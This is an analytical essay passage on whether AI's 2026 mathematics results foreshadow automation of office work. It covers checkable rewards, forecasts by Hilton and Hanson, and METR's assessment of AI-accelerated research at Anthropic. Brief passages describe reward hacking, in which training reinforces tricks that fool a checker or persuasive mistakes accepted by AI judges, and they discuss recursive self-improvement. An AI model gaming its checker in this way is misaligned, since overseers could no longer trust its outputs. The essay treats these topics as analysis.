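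Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University gives a different reason for the companies' interest. He told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that people see combining the insights of machine learning with "the precision you get from mathematics" as the key to general intelligence. Mathematics would then be more an ingredient of better AI than a proxy for other work. Office work would gain most where people can state precisely what they want, a narrower forecast than Sutherland's.

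### From shared abilities to a mere delay

Ryu offers everyday evidence that other work requires the same abilities. Between 2023 and early 2025, he tested ChatGPT on chores such as dividing the cost of 17 purchases among three campers, or finding a good hour for a call between Korea, Paris and California. The models failed at these chores, then began to succeed at about the time they began to solve Olympiad problems. Both chores are small pieces of office work that involve keeping several facts straight over many steps. This is one person's recollection, and the chores are mostly arithmetic, but the pattern is what we would expect if mathematics previews other intellectual work.

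Similarly, Wei said that many of the best models in 2025 could not write a fully coherent five-page report, while the Olympiad model wrote coherent proofs of five to ten pages.

A common objection, made by the economist Robin Hanson, is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Defenders of the preview view can answer that the most relevant mathematics was not so easy to check. Three former medallists had to grade the Olympiad proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research questions, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. If models improved at these tasks, they might also improve at legal memos, which experts also have to read. However, two partners in a law firm may never agree about a memo, whereas two experts who read a proof carefully usually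 end up agreeing.

Some skills that employers pay for have not improved as quickly. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped write a readable version of the unit distance proof, told the Washington Post that the top models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and hurry through the hard parts. Much white-collar work consists of explaining complicated things to people who have to act on them.

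Bubeck and Munchau disagree about whether AI can ask good questions. Bubeck says that OpenAI's models now ask questions good enough for people to consider writing papers about them. Munchau, writing after the Riemann proof, says that AI has yet to ask one interesting mathematical question. Bubeck's evidence comes from inside OpenAI, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. The premises establish that office work needs abilities that AI has shown in mathematics, but office work may need other things too. An audit requires careful reasoning, but also the client's records and the judgement to know which manager to ask about a strange payment. If AI lacks one of these, its progress in mathematics may not show how long it will take to acquire it.

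The best reply is that people have been wrong about barriers before. Bubeck recalls a debate, about a year and a half before the podcast, on whether larger language models would help resolve major open problems. At the start, roughly 80% of the room said this was impossible. Eight months later, he says, models were starting to do research-level mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with Yudkowsky that AI has now passed a warning sign people named long ago. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) objects to people who replace each such test with a new one once AI has passed it.

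This record is a reason to doubt claims that AI will never do some kind of office work, but it is much less useful for predicting when AI will do it. Forecasts of rapid replacement have failed too. Munchau mentions the best-known one, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists.

AI progress in programming, which is white-collar work, sometimes comes before progress in mathematics. One of the two OpenAI researchers said that a mathematician's conversation with ChatGPT reached its length limit after roughly 50 pages, while Codex could already work on very large codebases by summarising its earlier work. He expected mathematics to follow.

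### The argument from people

Bubeck also argues that learning mathematics trains people to think logically, which is why we teach it even to those who will never prove a theorem. He hopes that models will benefit in the same way.

People who are good at mathematics when young tend to succeed at other things too. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell, 2014) followed 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. Some forty years later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. These rates are far above those of the general population. Results in law and management are also hard to check, so this is the kind of link needed to argue that mathematics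 previews other intellectual work.

It does not follow that mathematics made them good lawyers. In 1924 the psychologist Edward Thorndike tested thousands of American high-school pupils twice, a year apart, to see whether some subjects improved reasoning more than others. The choice of subject made little difference. Pupils who took subjects such as mathematics reasoned well mainly because good thinkers tended to choose those subjects. That counts against Bubeck's reason for teaching mathematics, although a forecaster could still use the correlation if it held among models.

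Success in mathematics may well be weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a student. A teenager who masters calculus has had about as much practice as her classmates, so her success is strong evidence that she learns quickly. But a developer can give one model thousands of times as much mathematical practice as another, so a high score may reflect only the practice. In the previous section's formula for special effort, V(special) is small among schoolchildren and may be very large among models.

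Correlations among people also miss abilities that nearly everyone has. Mathematicians and lawyers can all remember yesterday's meeting and notice that a colleague is annoyed. These abilities vary too little to show up in a study of who succeeds, but a job may be impossible without them. Lubinski and his colleagues could assume their subjects had these abilities, but an employer has to check whether a model does.

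Abilities that go together in people can be completely separate in machines, as calculation shows. In Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, Noah Smith remembers a great-uncle who could multiply large numbers in his head, often faster than Smith could with a calculator. Such people used to be very valuable employees, and they could also read a letter and talk to a customer. Pocket calculators eventually beat them all at multiplication but could do neither of those other things.

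A language model is much less limited than a calculator. The same model that proves a theorem can draft a letter, and developers train it on text from almost every profession. It probably lies somewhere between the calculator and the mathematician. Researchers can roughly locate it by comparing the scores of many models, including by estimating a general capability factor. Their results are better evidence than any analogy with schoolchildren.

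### What the preview view predicts

If AI's weakness in other work is only a delay, it should lag mathematics by a short and similar time in every kind of white-collar work, including work whose results are hard to check. Wei's measure of task length is one way to compare levels. Suppose AI first handles 100-minute problems in mathematics in July 2025, and tasks of the same length in tax in May 2026, in contract review that July and in editing that September. The lags would be 10, 12 and 14 months, which would fit the view. If tax took 10 months but editing took 40, the view would be wrong about editing, and reporting only the average lag of 25 months would hide that error.

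The lag also has to stay roughly constant as tasks get longer. Suppose instead that it is 6 months for 10-minute tasks, 12 months for 100-minute tasks and 24 months for 1,000-minute tasks. It doubles each time the task becomes ten times longer, so AI would manage a 10,000-minute project, about a month of office work, four years after it managed a mathematical problem of that length. Office work would still follow mathematics, but anybody who had planned for a one-year lag would be badly wrong. (All these figures are invented.)

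Gans is the only one of these people who states a lag, and his "year or so" ends around October 2027. As he words it, the forecast could come true because workers are anxious, even if AI does little of their work. A stricter version would require AI to match professionals by then on the middle part of most office tasks, the equivalent of writing the letter.

Extrapolating from the past four years, Bubeck suggested that AI systems would be able to think for weeks at a time within a year, and for years at a time within two years. If he is right and office work trails mathematics by a year, then by about 2028 AI would be doing office projects that take a person weeks, and by about 2029 projects that take years.

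## The case that mathematics runs ahead because its answers can be checked

AI may be further ahead in mathematics than in other work because a computer can check the answers. Developers can then train a model on a huge number of problems without paying anyone to mark them. On this view, AI will reach other kinds of work in order of how cheaply and quickly somebody can judge the results. On the previous view, the lag behind mathematics should be short and similar for all kinds of work. If the lag depends on checking, it should be short for programming and could be very long for work that nobody can judge for a year, or that experts disagree about.

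### How cheap checking produces fast progress

In training with checkable rewards, the developer supplies a problem, the model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training reinforces the correct ones. The developer then repeats the process with harder problems.

Training problems have to get harder as a model improves because it learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If it makes eight attempts at a problem and all of them succeed or all of them fail, there are no better attempts to reinforce or worse ones to discourage. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the problem is much too easy or too hard.

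Every step is fast with proofs. A program can produce new statements by changing the conditions of known theorems. A thousand copies of the model can attempt each statement at once, and Lean accepts or rejects a short proof in seconds. Once the model can prove most statements that need ten lines, the developer gives it statements that need thirty. The check is also very hard to fool. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers worked on an inert export of the Riemann proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. A check that is hard to fool matters in training too, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including tricks.

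Now suppose the model has to set next year's price for a software subscription, and the company will judge the price by that year's profit. Someone first has to describe the customers, rivals and costs, and much of that information isn't written down. The company can't try a thousand different prices on the same customers for the same year. The result arrives twelve months later and also depends on rivals and the economy, so training may reinforce a bad price because profit was high for other reasons. There is also no obvious way to rank pricing problems from easy to hard.

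Removing the luck would be expensive. Suppose the better of two prices raises profit by 2%, while profits at similar companies vary by 10% for unrelated reasons. If 200 companies try each price for a year, the standard error of the difference is 10% × √(2/200), or 1%, so the 2% effect only just stands out from chance. It would take 400 company-years to learn which of two prices is better. (The numbers are invented.)

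Faster feedback exists, but it doesn't measure long-term results. An online shop can show two prices to different visitors and compare sales within a week. The shop can't tell from those sales whether customers will later feel cheated and cancel, so a model trained on them might learn to raise revenue this week in ways that reduce it next year.

A developer could also simulate the customers. Timothy B. Lee's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, in Understanding AI, uses what roboticists call the sim-to-real gap to explain why this often fails. The start-up Figure taught a robot to walk by giving it years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any changes. Walking is easier to simulate because the floor, as one robotics executive put it, "doesn't do anything." Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this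 way because the forces between hand and hammer are complicated, and a small error in the simulation can teach the robot a technique that fails in reality.

Lee compares mathematics and programming to walking because their rules are exact, so a model can practise under the same rules that apply to real work. Almost every white-collar profession involves other people, who are far harder to simulate than an object like a hammer. For example, a model that practises on simulated subscribers who are slightly too patient will learn to set prices that real subscribers won't pay. Lee therefore doubts that AI will disrupt finance, law or architecture in 2027 the way it disrupted software in 2026.

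### Other advantages of mathematics

A mathematical problem also contains nearly everything needed to solve it. The model may need published theorems, but it doesn't need to find out, as an office worker might, which customer is about to leave or what the chief executive promised the board.

Failed attempts also do little harm. Four mathematicians spent a few months trying AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates programs, scores them and builds on the best. By late May 2025 they had tried it on 67 problems, and Quanta Magazine reports that it improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them. The other 44 attempts harmed nobody, whereas a lawyer who filed 67 motions and won only 23 would have harmed many clients. Defector, in an essay on mathematicians' anxiety about AI, identifies the same advantage in Lean, where the only response to a failed proof is to try again.

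Attempts at a mathematical problem also don't have to wait for a client, colleague or physical event, whereas agents negotiating a lease would have to wait for the landlord to reply, however many agents there were. According to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*, OpenAI's 10,000 agents took 88 hours to reach their Navier–Stokes result.

Because mathematics has all these advantages, its progress can't show which of them matters most. Other tasks have only some of them. An accountant can easily check whether two ledgers agree, but may need an invoice that is in somebody's desk drawer. A translator has the whole poem on the page, but critics will disagree about the translation.

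Even in mathematics, a formal check covers only part of what people care about. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof turned out in October to differ in places from its formal version, although the mismatch doesn't prove the result wrong. Lean had checked only some of the papers OpenAI released that month, and by mid-October the company had withdrawn three and revised 14.

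If AI succeeds in mathematics because answers are easy to check, it should be weaker in the parts of mathematics that are hard to judge. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, distinguishes solving puzzles from generating ideas. He invents the "Goedecke set", the whole numbers whose digits add up to a prime, to show how hard ideas are to judge. Anyone can define such a set, but it can take years or decades to find out whether a concept is worth having. AI's record so far fits this prediction, since its famous results are mostly answers to questions that people had already asked. It would fit less well if mathematicians found an important new theory in the Riemann proof.

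Checking can't fully explain why models do better in some areas of mathematics than in others, though. Before the 2026 breakthroughs, Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models were good at proving inequalities but poor at algebraic geometry and number theory, even though proofs in all three are either right or wrong. He suspected that developers had more data on inequalities, or could generate it more easily, and that writing code helped more with them. AI's most famous result has since come in number theory, so the weakness there did not last long.

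### Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton based a detailed forecast on the fact that mathematical answers can be checked. He is a former set theorist who works at ARC, an AI safety research organisation, and helped develop GSM8K, a 2021 test of school mathematics. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (Hilton, 2025), he called it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s, AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs, while world output still grew by less than 10% a year. He deliberately excluded scenarios with a catastrophe or coordinated slowdown, and scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development.

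In the second half of 2025, Hilton thought vastly superhuman mathematics was a serious possibility within four to eight years, or between about 2029 and 2033. He doesn't appear to have been writing earlier, because he mentions AI's Olympiad gold medal from July 2025 and reaches 2033 by adding two four-year periods to the present.

His main reason was historical. Where automatic feedback is cheap, as in board games and video games, fairly little research has been enough to produce superhuman AI. A fixed collection of human solutions can't take a model far beyond the people who wrote it, so he named two further ingredients that, with enough scale, seemed sufficient:

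- **Automatic problem generation.** The problems must be varied enough to cover most of the mathematics people care about, and their difficulty must rise in small steps.
- **Reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics.** People express what interests them in ordinary language, but a checker that is hard to fool probably needs something closer to Lean.

He expected hard-to-check work to improve too, partly because larger models are better at everything and partly because skills learned on checkable tasks would transfer. Where this improvement was too slow, he expected companies to eventually pay for expensive real-world feedback, such as the results of running a business for a year. Building the means to collect that feedback could take several years, so he thought a lag of two to five years or more was "quite plausible".

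AI is advancing in mathematics faster than Hilton forecast. About a year after making the forecast, he wrote in *The future of human mathematics* that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace, and that he now expected superhuman theorem proving before the end of the decade. The essay still treats the Riemann hypothesis as a problem for future AI, so he seems to have written it before the November proof. Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in July 2026, told Understanding AI in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he expected AI to be "robustly superhuman" at professional mathematics "very shortly".

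But AI has not met Hilton's definition of vastly superhuman. He meant a system that would take any problem a mathematician could solve informally within about ten years and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. The Riemann hypothesis was harder than such problems, but Claude needed about six weeks and Alpöge's direction. Hilton's system would also have to be reliable, and GPT-6 Astra solved only two of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems on its own. Nobody knows how many of the other 66 a mathematician could have solved in ten years, so this result doesn't measure exactly how far AI has to go.

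Translation into formal mathematics has also arrived early. Alpöge could not have written 17 million lines of Lean by hand. A smaller project gives a better idea of the time saved. In June, Lean (2026) described how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey had used Claude to help formally verify a safety component of Move, a programming language for financial contracts. This took 27 working days, about a quarter of the five to six months estimated without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, while new proof strategies still needed human insight. Progress in problem generation is harder to judge from outside because the companies do it as part of training their models.

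Hilton also thought a temporary slowdown in mathematics was possible, though he wouldn't have bet on one, and there has been no sign of it. A commenter on his post quoted a bolder forecast, made by L Rudolf L in February 2025, that Google DeepMind would solve a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026 with little immediate effect outside mathematics. L Rudolf L was right about the date but wrong about the company.

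We can't yet score Hilton's forecast for white-collar work, which covers the years up to 2033. His reasoning implies, however, that the lag in office work depends on when companies start collecting expensive feedback and how long that takes, and early success in mathematics needn't change either. Suppose AI was expected to succeed at mathematics in 2030 and at office work in 2033. If it succeeds at mathematics in 2027 instead, office work may still take until 2033, which would double the lag from three years to six. Anyone who had moved their forecast for office work from 2033 to 2030 would then be wrong.

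Hilton's other argument for slow automation was based on AI companies' revenue. They were taking in tens of billions of dollars a year, which he put at around 0.01% of world output. OpenAI projected tenfold growth over four years. If the whole industry grew at that rate for eight years, its revenue would reach about 1% of world output by 2033. He therefore doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by then.

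He called this extrapolation naive, and its result depends heavily on the growth rate. If revenue grew tenfold every three years instead of every four, it would reach about 4.6% by 2033. Hilton acknowledged that revenue also understates what AI does for customers. A firm that pays $1,000 for work that used to cost $10,000 adds only $1,000 to the AI company's sales. The calculation gives reason to doubt that AI will do most white-collar work by 2033, but it is too imprecise to separate 1% from 5%.

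### Hanson's case for decades

In November 2026 Robin Hanson defended a much longer lag on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He begins by arguing that a country might do fairly well if it trained its students only in mathematics and gave the best ones its most important jobs, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other difficult things easily. But the country would not get rich by selling mathematical consulting to the world, because demand is far too small.

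Hanson thinks AI companies are closer to the second case. In his view, this depends mainly on how many dimensions intelligence has. If there are only a few, a model that becomes brilliant at mathematics has learned general ways of learning and should soon pick up accounting, but if there are many, developers have to work on each kind of task separately. He bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks that a machine could discover through mathematics. If he is right, even an explosive improvement in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

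As evidence, Hanson observes that the total wages of programmers have not noticeably risen, although coding is where AI helps most. He says economists would predict a rise if AI made programmers much more productive. But that prediction depends on demand. If each programmer produces twice as much and customers buy twice as much software at half the price, total wages stay the same. Hanson also says that AI companies' revenue has plateaued, which doesn't fit press reports of rapid growth at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

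One reader replied that it was too early to look at wages, because software engineers had seen the benefits of AI agents for about a year, and the quicker executives for perhaps half that. None had yet been through an end-of-year review or a hiring plan with this knowledge. This is a good answer to the wage evidence, but it gives no reason to expect a large effect later.

Another reader blamed organisations for the delay. If he used AI to rewrite a software library to run three times faster, his colleagues might still refuse it, because they would have to understand the changes and trust the AI that made them. He thought mathematicians were similarly reluctant to accept AI proofs, and asked how long they would need to evaluate even a tenth of several thousand important results. He thought AI could be extremely capable for years before this was visible in the economy. He rejects Hanson's view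 of what AI can do, but his forecast of slow diffusion is close to Hanson's.

His comparison with mathematics is only half right. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, before anyone understood it. Tristan Buckmaster held back a result in September because Lean had not yet verified it, according to Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians can accept a formal proof without trusting the AI, because they trust the checker. Easy checking therefore helps AI both when a company trains the model and when somebody has to decide whether to use its work. A manager who receives a 40-page market analysis has no such checker, and may need days to decide whether to believe it. In work that is hard to check, AI's economic effects should lag even further behind mathematics than its abilities do.

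### The chess precedent

AI has already overtaken people at chess. *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (New Savanna, 2026) describes how researchers long treated the game as a benchmark for intelligence. Chess suited computers because it is finite and has exact rules. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could not hold a conversation or file a tax return, and its victory gave almost no indication of when a computer would be able to.

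The next generation of game programs learned by practice. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi by playing millions of games against itself. Self-play provides everything the training loop needs. The rules determine who won, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the difficulty is always about right. AlphaZero's skill at Go was useless for anything else, but DeepMind reused the learning algorithm in AlphaProof, one of its two Olympiad systems of 2024.

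People still play chess, and they can still understand the engines' play. Dahlgren points out in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* that most moves by Stockfish, the leading engine, look standard to experts, with an occasional surprise. She suggests that AI proofs may likewise remain understandable.

According to Boston Review, mathematicians have been passing around a half-serious syllogism: people said AI could never solve Go, AlphaZero solved it, mathematics is also a game, and so AI will solve mathematics. Unlike Go, mathematics has no opponent to keep the difficulty right, which is why Hilton's forecast needed automatic problem generation. Still, the conclusion looks much better now than it did in 2025. In September of that year, traders on the prediction market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* gave an 18% chance that, before anyone built artificial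 general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), AI would solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve. The market's creator recalled that people used to think grandmaster-level chess would need AGI too.

Superhuman chess was very weak evidence about office work, because Deep Blue and AlphaZero could only play games. The new mathematical systems are general language models, so their results may be better evidence. *Import AI 442* (Clark, 2026) describes a shift from highly specialised mathematical models to general-purpose ones. Claude uses the same parameters for contracts and proofs, so training on one can at least affect its performance on the other.

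People who accept the checking argument disagree mainly about how far mathematical ability generalises. Lovre, in *prediction on mathematics and ai*, agrees that almost unlimited self-play will make AI superhuman in pure mathematics first. He expects applied mathematics and AI research to follow soon after, because he thinks mathematical ability generalises far. Hilton thinks specialised mathematics transfers only a little in people and usually less in machines. He argues that as a model moves beyond human level, more of its skill will consist of specialist intuitions that are no use elsewhere. If he is right, the latest mathematical breakthroughs are weaker evidence about office work than the earlier ones. For example, learning to follow a ten-step argument might help a model with a contract, but learning to build chains of theta lifts probably won't.

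Hanson mentions a different reason to doubt the chess precedent. AI is also good at writing essays, which nobody can check automatically, probably because developers trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Models can therefore also become competent by learning from plentiful examples, which exist for many office tasks. Imitation probably won't make a model much better than the people it imitates, but that level is good enough for an ordinary sales report.

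### Can models do the checking?

The most serious reply to the checking argument is that AI may not need formal checks, even in mathematics. Lee credits the formal proof checker Lean with much of the progress. But a reader of Hilton's forecast strongly suspected that the 2025 Olympiad results had come from models good at checking ordinary written proofs. He pointed out that people have always checked proofs that way, and mathematics has still advanced. If the same method works for other tasks that are fairly easy to check, AI should become very capable at those too.

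Hilton agreed that formal proof probably hadn't driven the Olympiad results. He guessed that developers still relied on known answers or reference solutions, which don't exist for problems that nobody has solved. He also thought AI judges would be less robust than human ones.

Robustness matters especially on the hardest problems, where few attempts are correct. Suppose a model acting as judge accepts 99% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, 99% of the accepted proofs will be too, and training on them will work well. But if only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, the judge will usually accept that one along with about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of accepted proofs will be correct. Training on them would mostly reinforce persuasive mistakes. Lean accepts practically no wrong proofs, so it works even when only one attempt in a million is correct.

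This is less discouraging for office work than it looks, because most employers need a model to do ordinary work reliably, not to do what no professional has ever done. An imperfect judge might be good enough for that, provided it catches 99% of errors. The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges of office work come close to that rate.

AI has progressed quickly on at least two tests that lack formal checks. On First Proof, the set of unpublished research problems graded by mathematicians, the top AI systems solved a few problems in February 2026, six or seven out of ten in June and nine out of ten in October, according to Hindustan Times. On GDPval, where the model receives a document and has to produce another, the best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year, according to Lee. Neither test shows how the companies trained their models, and GDPval leaves out the clients and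 colleagues that Lee considers the real obstacle. But the GDPval scores are evidence against any version of the checking argument in which AI barely improves at office tasks.

Formal checking is also spreading beyond mathematics. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. Compression software has a precise standard of success, since decompressing a file must return the original, but nobody can write down a comparable standard for good legal advice.

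Hilton expects software tasks that are easy to check to stay close to mathematics and those that are harder to check to lag. He thinks most tasks in the economy are harder to check, but that firms will probably reorganise many of them to suit AI. An insurer could, for instance, replace free-text claims with forms that a program can verify. Such changes would make work easier to check without better models, but Hilton thinks they may take longer than waiting for the models to improve.

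## The case that mathematics matters mainly through AI research

Hilton left AI research out of his forecast. AI's success in mathematics may be weak direct evidence of how it will do in law or accounting, but may still matter a great deal to both fields if the methods behind it also produce AI that is good at building AI. Better models would then arrive sooner and could take over office work that today's models do badly.

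A commenter on Hilton's forecast thought the omission might matter a lot. The commenter expected AI research to speed up substantially once AI was cheap, fast and superhuman at every task that is easy to check, since it could then do much of the coding and some small experiments. Fully automating research engineering might make AI progress about three times as fast, but would also require skill at some tasks that are hard to check. The commenter still found it plausible that AI would be superhuman at mathematics for several years before it could do most white-collar jobs.

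Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a starker version of the argument, claiming that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything testable, including improving AI. In the same statement, which thezvi reprints, he compares the proof to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. A bomb normally needs about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 15%, and the same process can finish it.

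Yudkowsky is worried about human extinction and was not forecasting changes in office work. Applying his statement to office work requires three more assumptions. Skill at checkable problems has to carry over to the engineering in AI research, and that engineering has to be a large part of what limits AI progress. Faster AI progress then has to reach office work, including the parts that nobody can easily test.

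### How much of AI research can be tested

Some AI research can be tested as easily as a sum. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model, asks them to make it run as fast as possible, and times the result. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

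The co-founder, Jack Clark, describes most AI research as "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as debugging and adjusting settings. He gave about a 60% chance that an AI system will train a more powerful successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expected this to happen first with smaller models, because the most advanced ones cost far more and depend on the work of many people. His company would profit if he were right, but the timing test is at least a measurement.

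Other research is harder to test. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a training method on a small model, and scores each by how well the model then predicts text it has not seen. The agent can rank all 100 within days. But the top score will be partly luck, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. Training the large model 100 times to find out would cost too much. Researchers also have to choose which questions to study, and there is no score for that choice.

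OpenAI's data show a similar division. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents became more common across the stages of OpenAI's research between January and August 2026, but rarely did high-level planning. People also had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had more computing power by then, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

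Agents have done worse when given a whole research question. In the study described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they worked on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. They did the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Epoch AI answered the question "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" with "Not yet" in the subtitle of an article on October 9. (R&D is research and development.)

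### Does better engineering speed up progress?

AI might speed up research without being a good researcher. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists the tasks where AI would help most, including turning instructions into code, running experiments, finding bugs and flagging runs that go wrong. A company benefits from help with all of these even if its models never produce an original idea.

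How much it gains depends on what else takes time. AI as Normal Technology appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does half the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI did nine-tenths of the work at that speed, the job would go about nine times faster. Automating the chores on the list could therefore double the pace of research, but a tenfold gain would require AI to take over some of the judgement as well.

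The best evidence on the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Mowshowitz quotes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one). Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement allowed for a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times.

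METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of today's speed-up. By simple arithmetic, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. AI mostly contributed by assisting people, who remain in charge of the research.

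This persuaded some people who had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and now says he was seriously wrong.

Outsiders have to take much of it on trust, however, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. In the statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

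The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public part of the evidence differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If an index that used to rise 10 points a year now rises 19, but 5 of those points came from a single jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year. That is 1.4 times the old pace, which is also Ord's estimate. Rodriguez reports a reply from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic did not redact. That may be true, but readers cannot judge the main reason if it was redacted.

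Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using its most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under Amdahl's law, this is consistent with a doubled pace if the staff's own work makes up about 55% of the time that progress takes, and the rest goes on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

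The staff may also be exaggerating. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people thought AI had doubled the value of their work as of March, but METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects its employees remembered its earlier findings of a gap between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are.

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from start to finish while people supervise. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

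I would not lean on that extrapolation.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A share like this can also rise without AI taking over anything that people did. Suppose people lead 100 projects and Claude adds 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. If every project counts equally, Claude now leads 26% of them, though people still lead the same 100.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Rodriguez. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that July's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic superseded its August finding in a later filing for its share sale, which stated, based partly on what the company expects from its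 next models, that it had crossed the threshold of two years' progress in one.

Evidence from other companies is thinner. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed. The claim could encourage investors to buy shares, and Pichai gave no measurement comparable to METR's.

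### From faster research to office work

METR's doubling applies to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. This is a serious gap in the argument, because much office work is messy. If AI research improves only what researchers can measure, faster research will widen the lead of checkable work, and how far other work lags will still depend on how easily it can be checked.

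One recent test suggests that models can score very well on a capabilities index without being good enough to employ, at least at Epoch AI. Epoch's *Our latest work* lists a November 17 trial of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that score highest on its capabilities index. METR used a version of that index to measure the acceleration.

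Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* explains why the same progress can support opposite forecasts. An optimist sees AI automating more research tasks, each of which helps to automate the next. A sceptic may think that AI is automating the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and assess, so rapid progress only means that it will run out of them and stall sooner. Researchers can't easily tell in advance whether progress will stall.

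Even without a wall, the loop may be too weak to keep itself going. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to yield a further improvement k times as large. The loop sustains itself if k is at least 1, because the additions then never shrink. If k is below 1, the total is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), times the original improvement. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a k between 0.1 and 0.2, so it adds only 11% to 25% to the original improvement.

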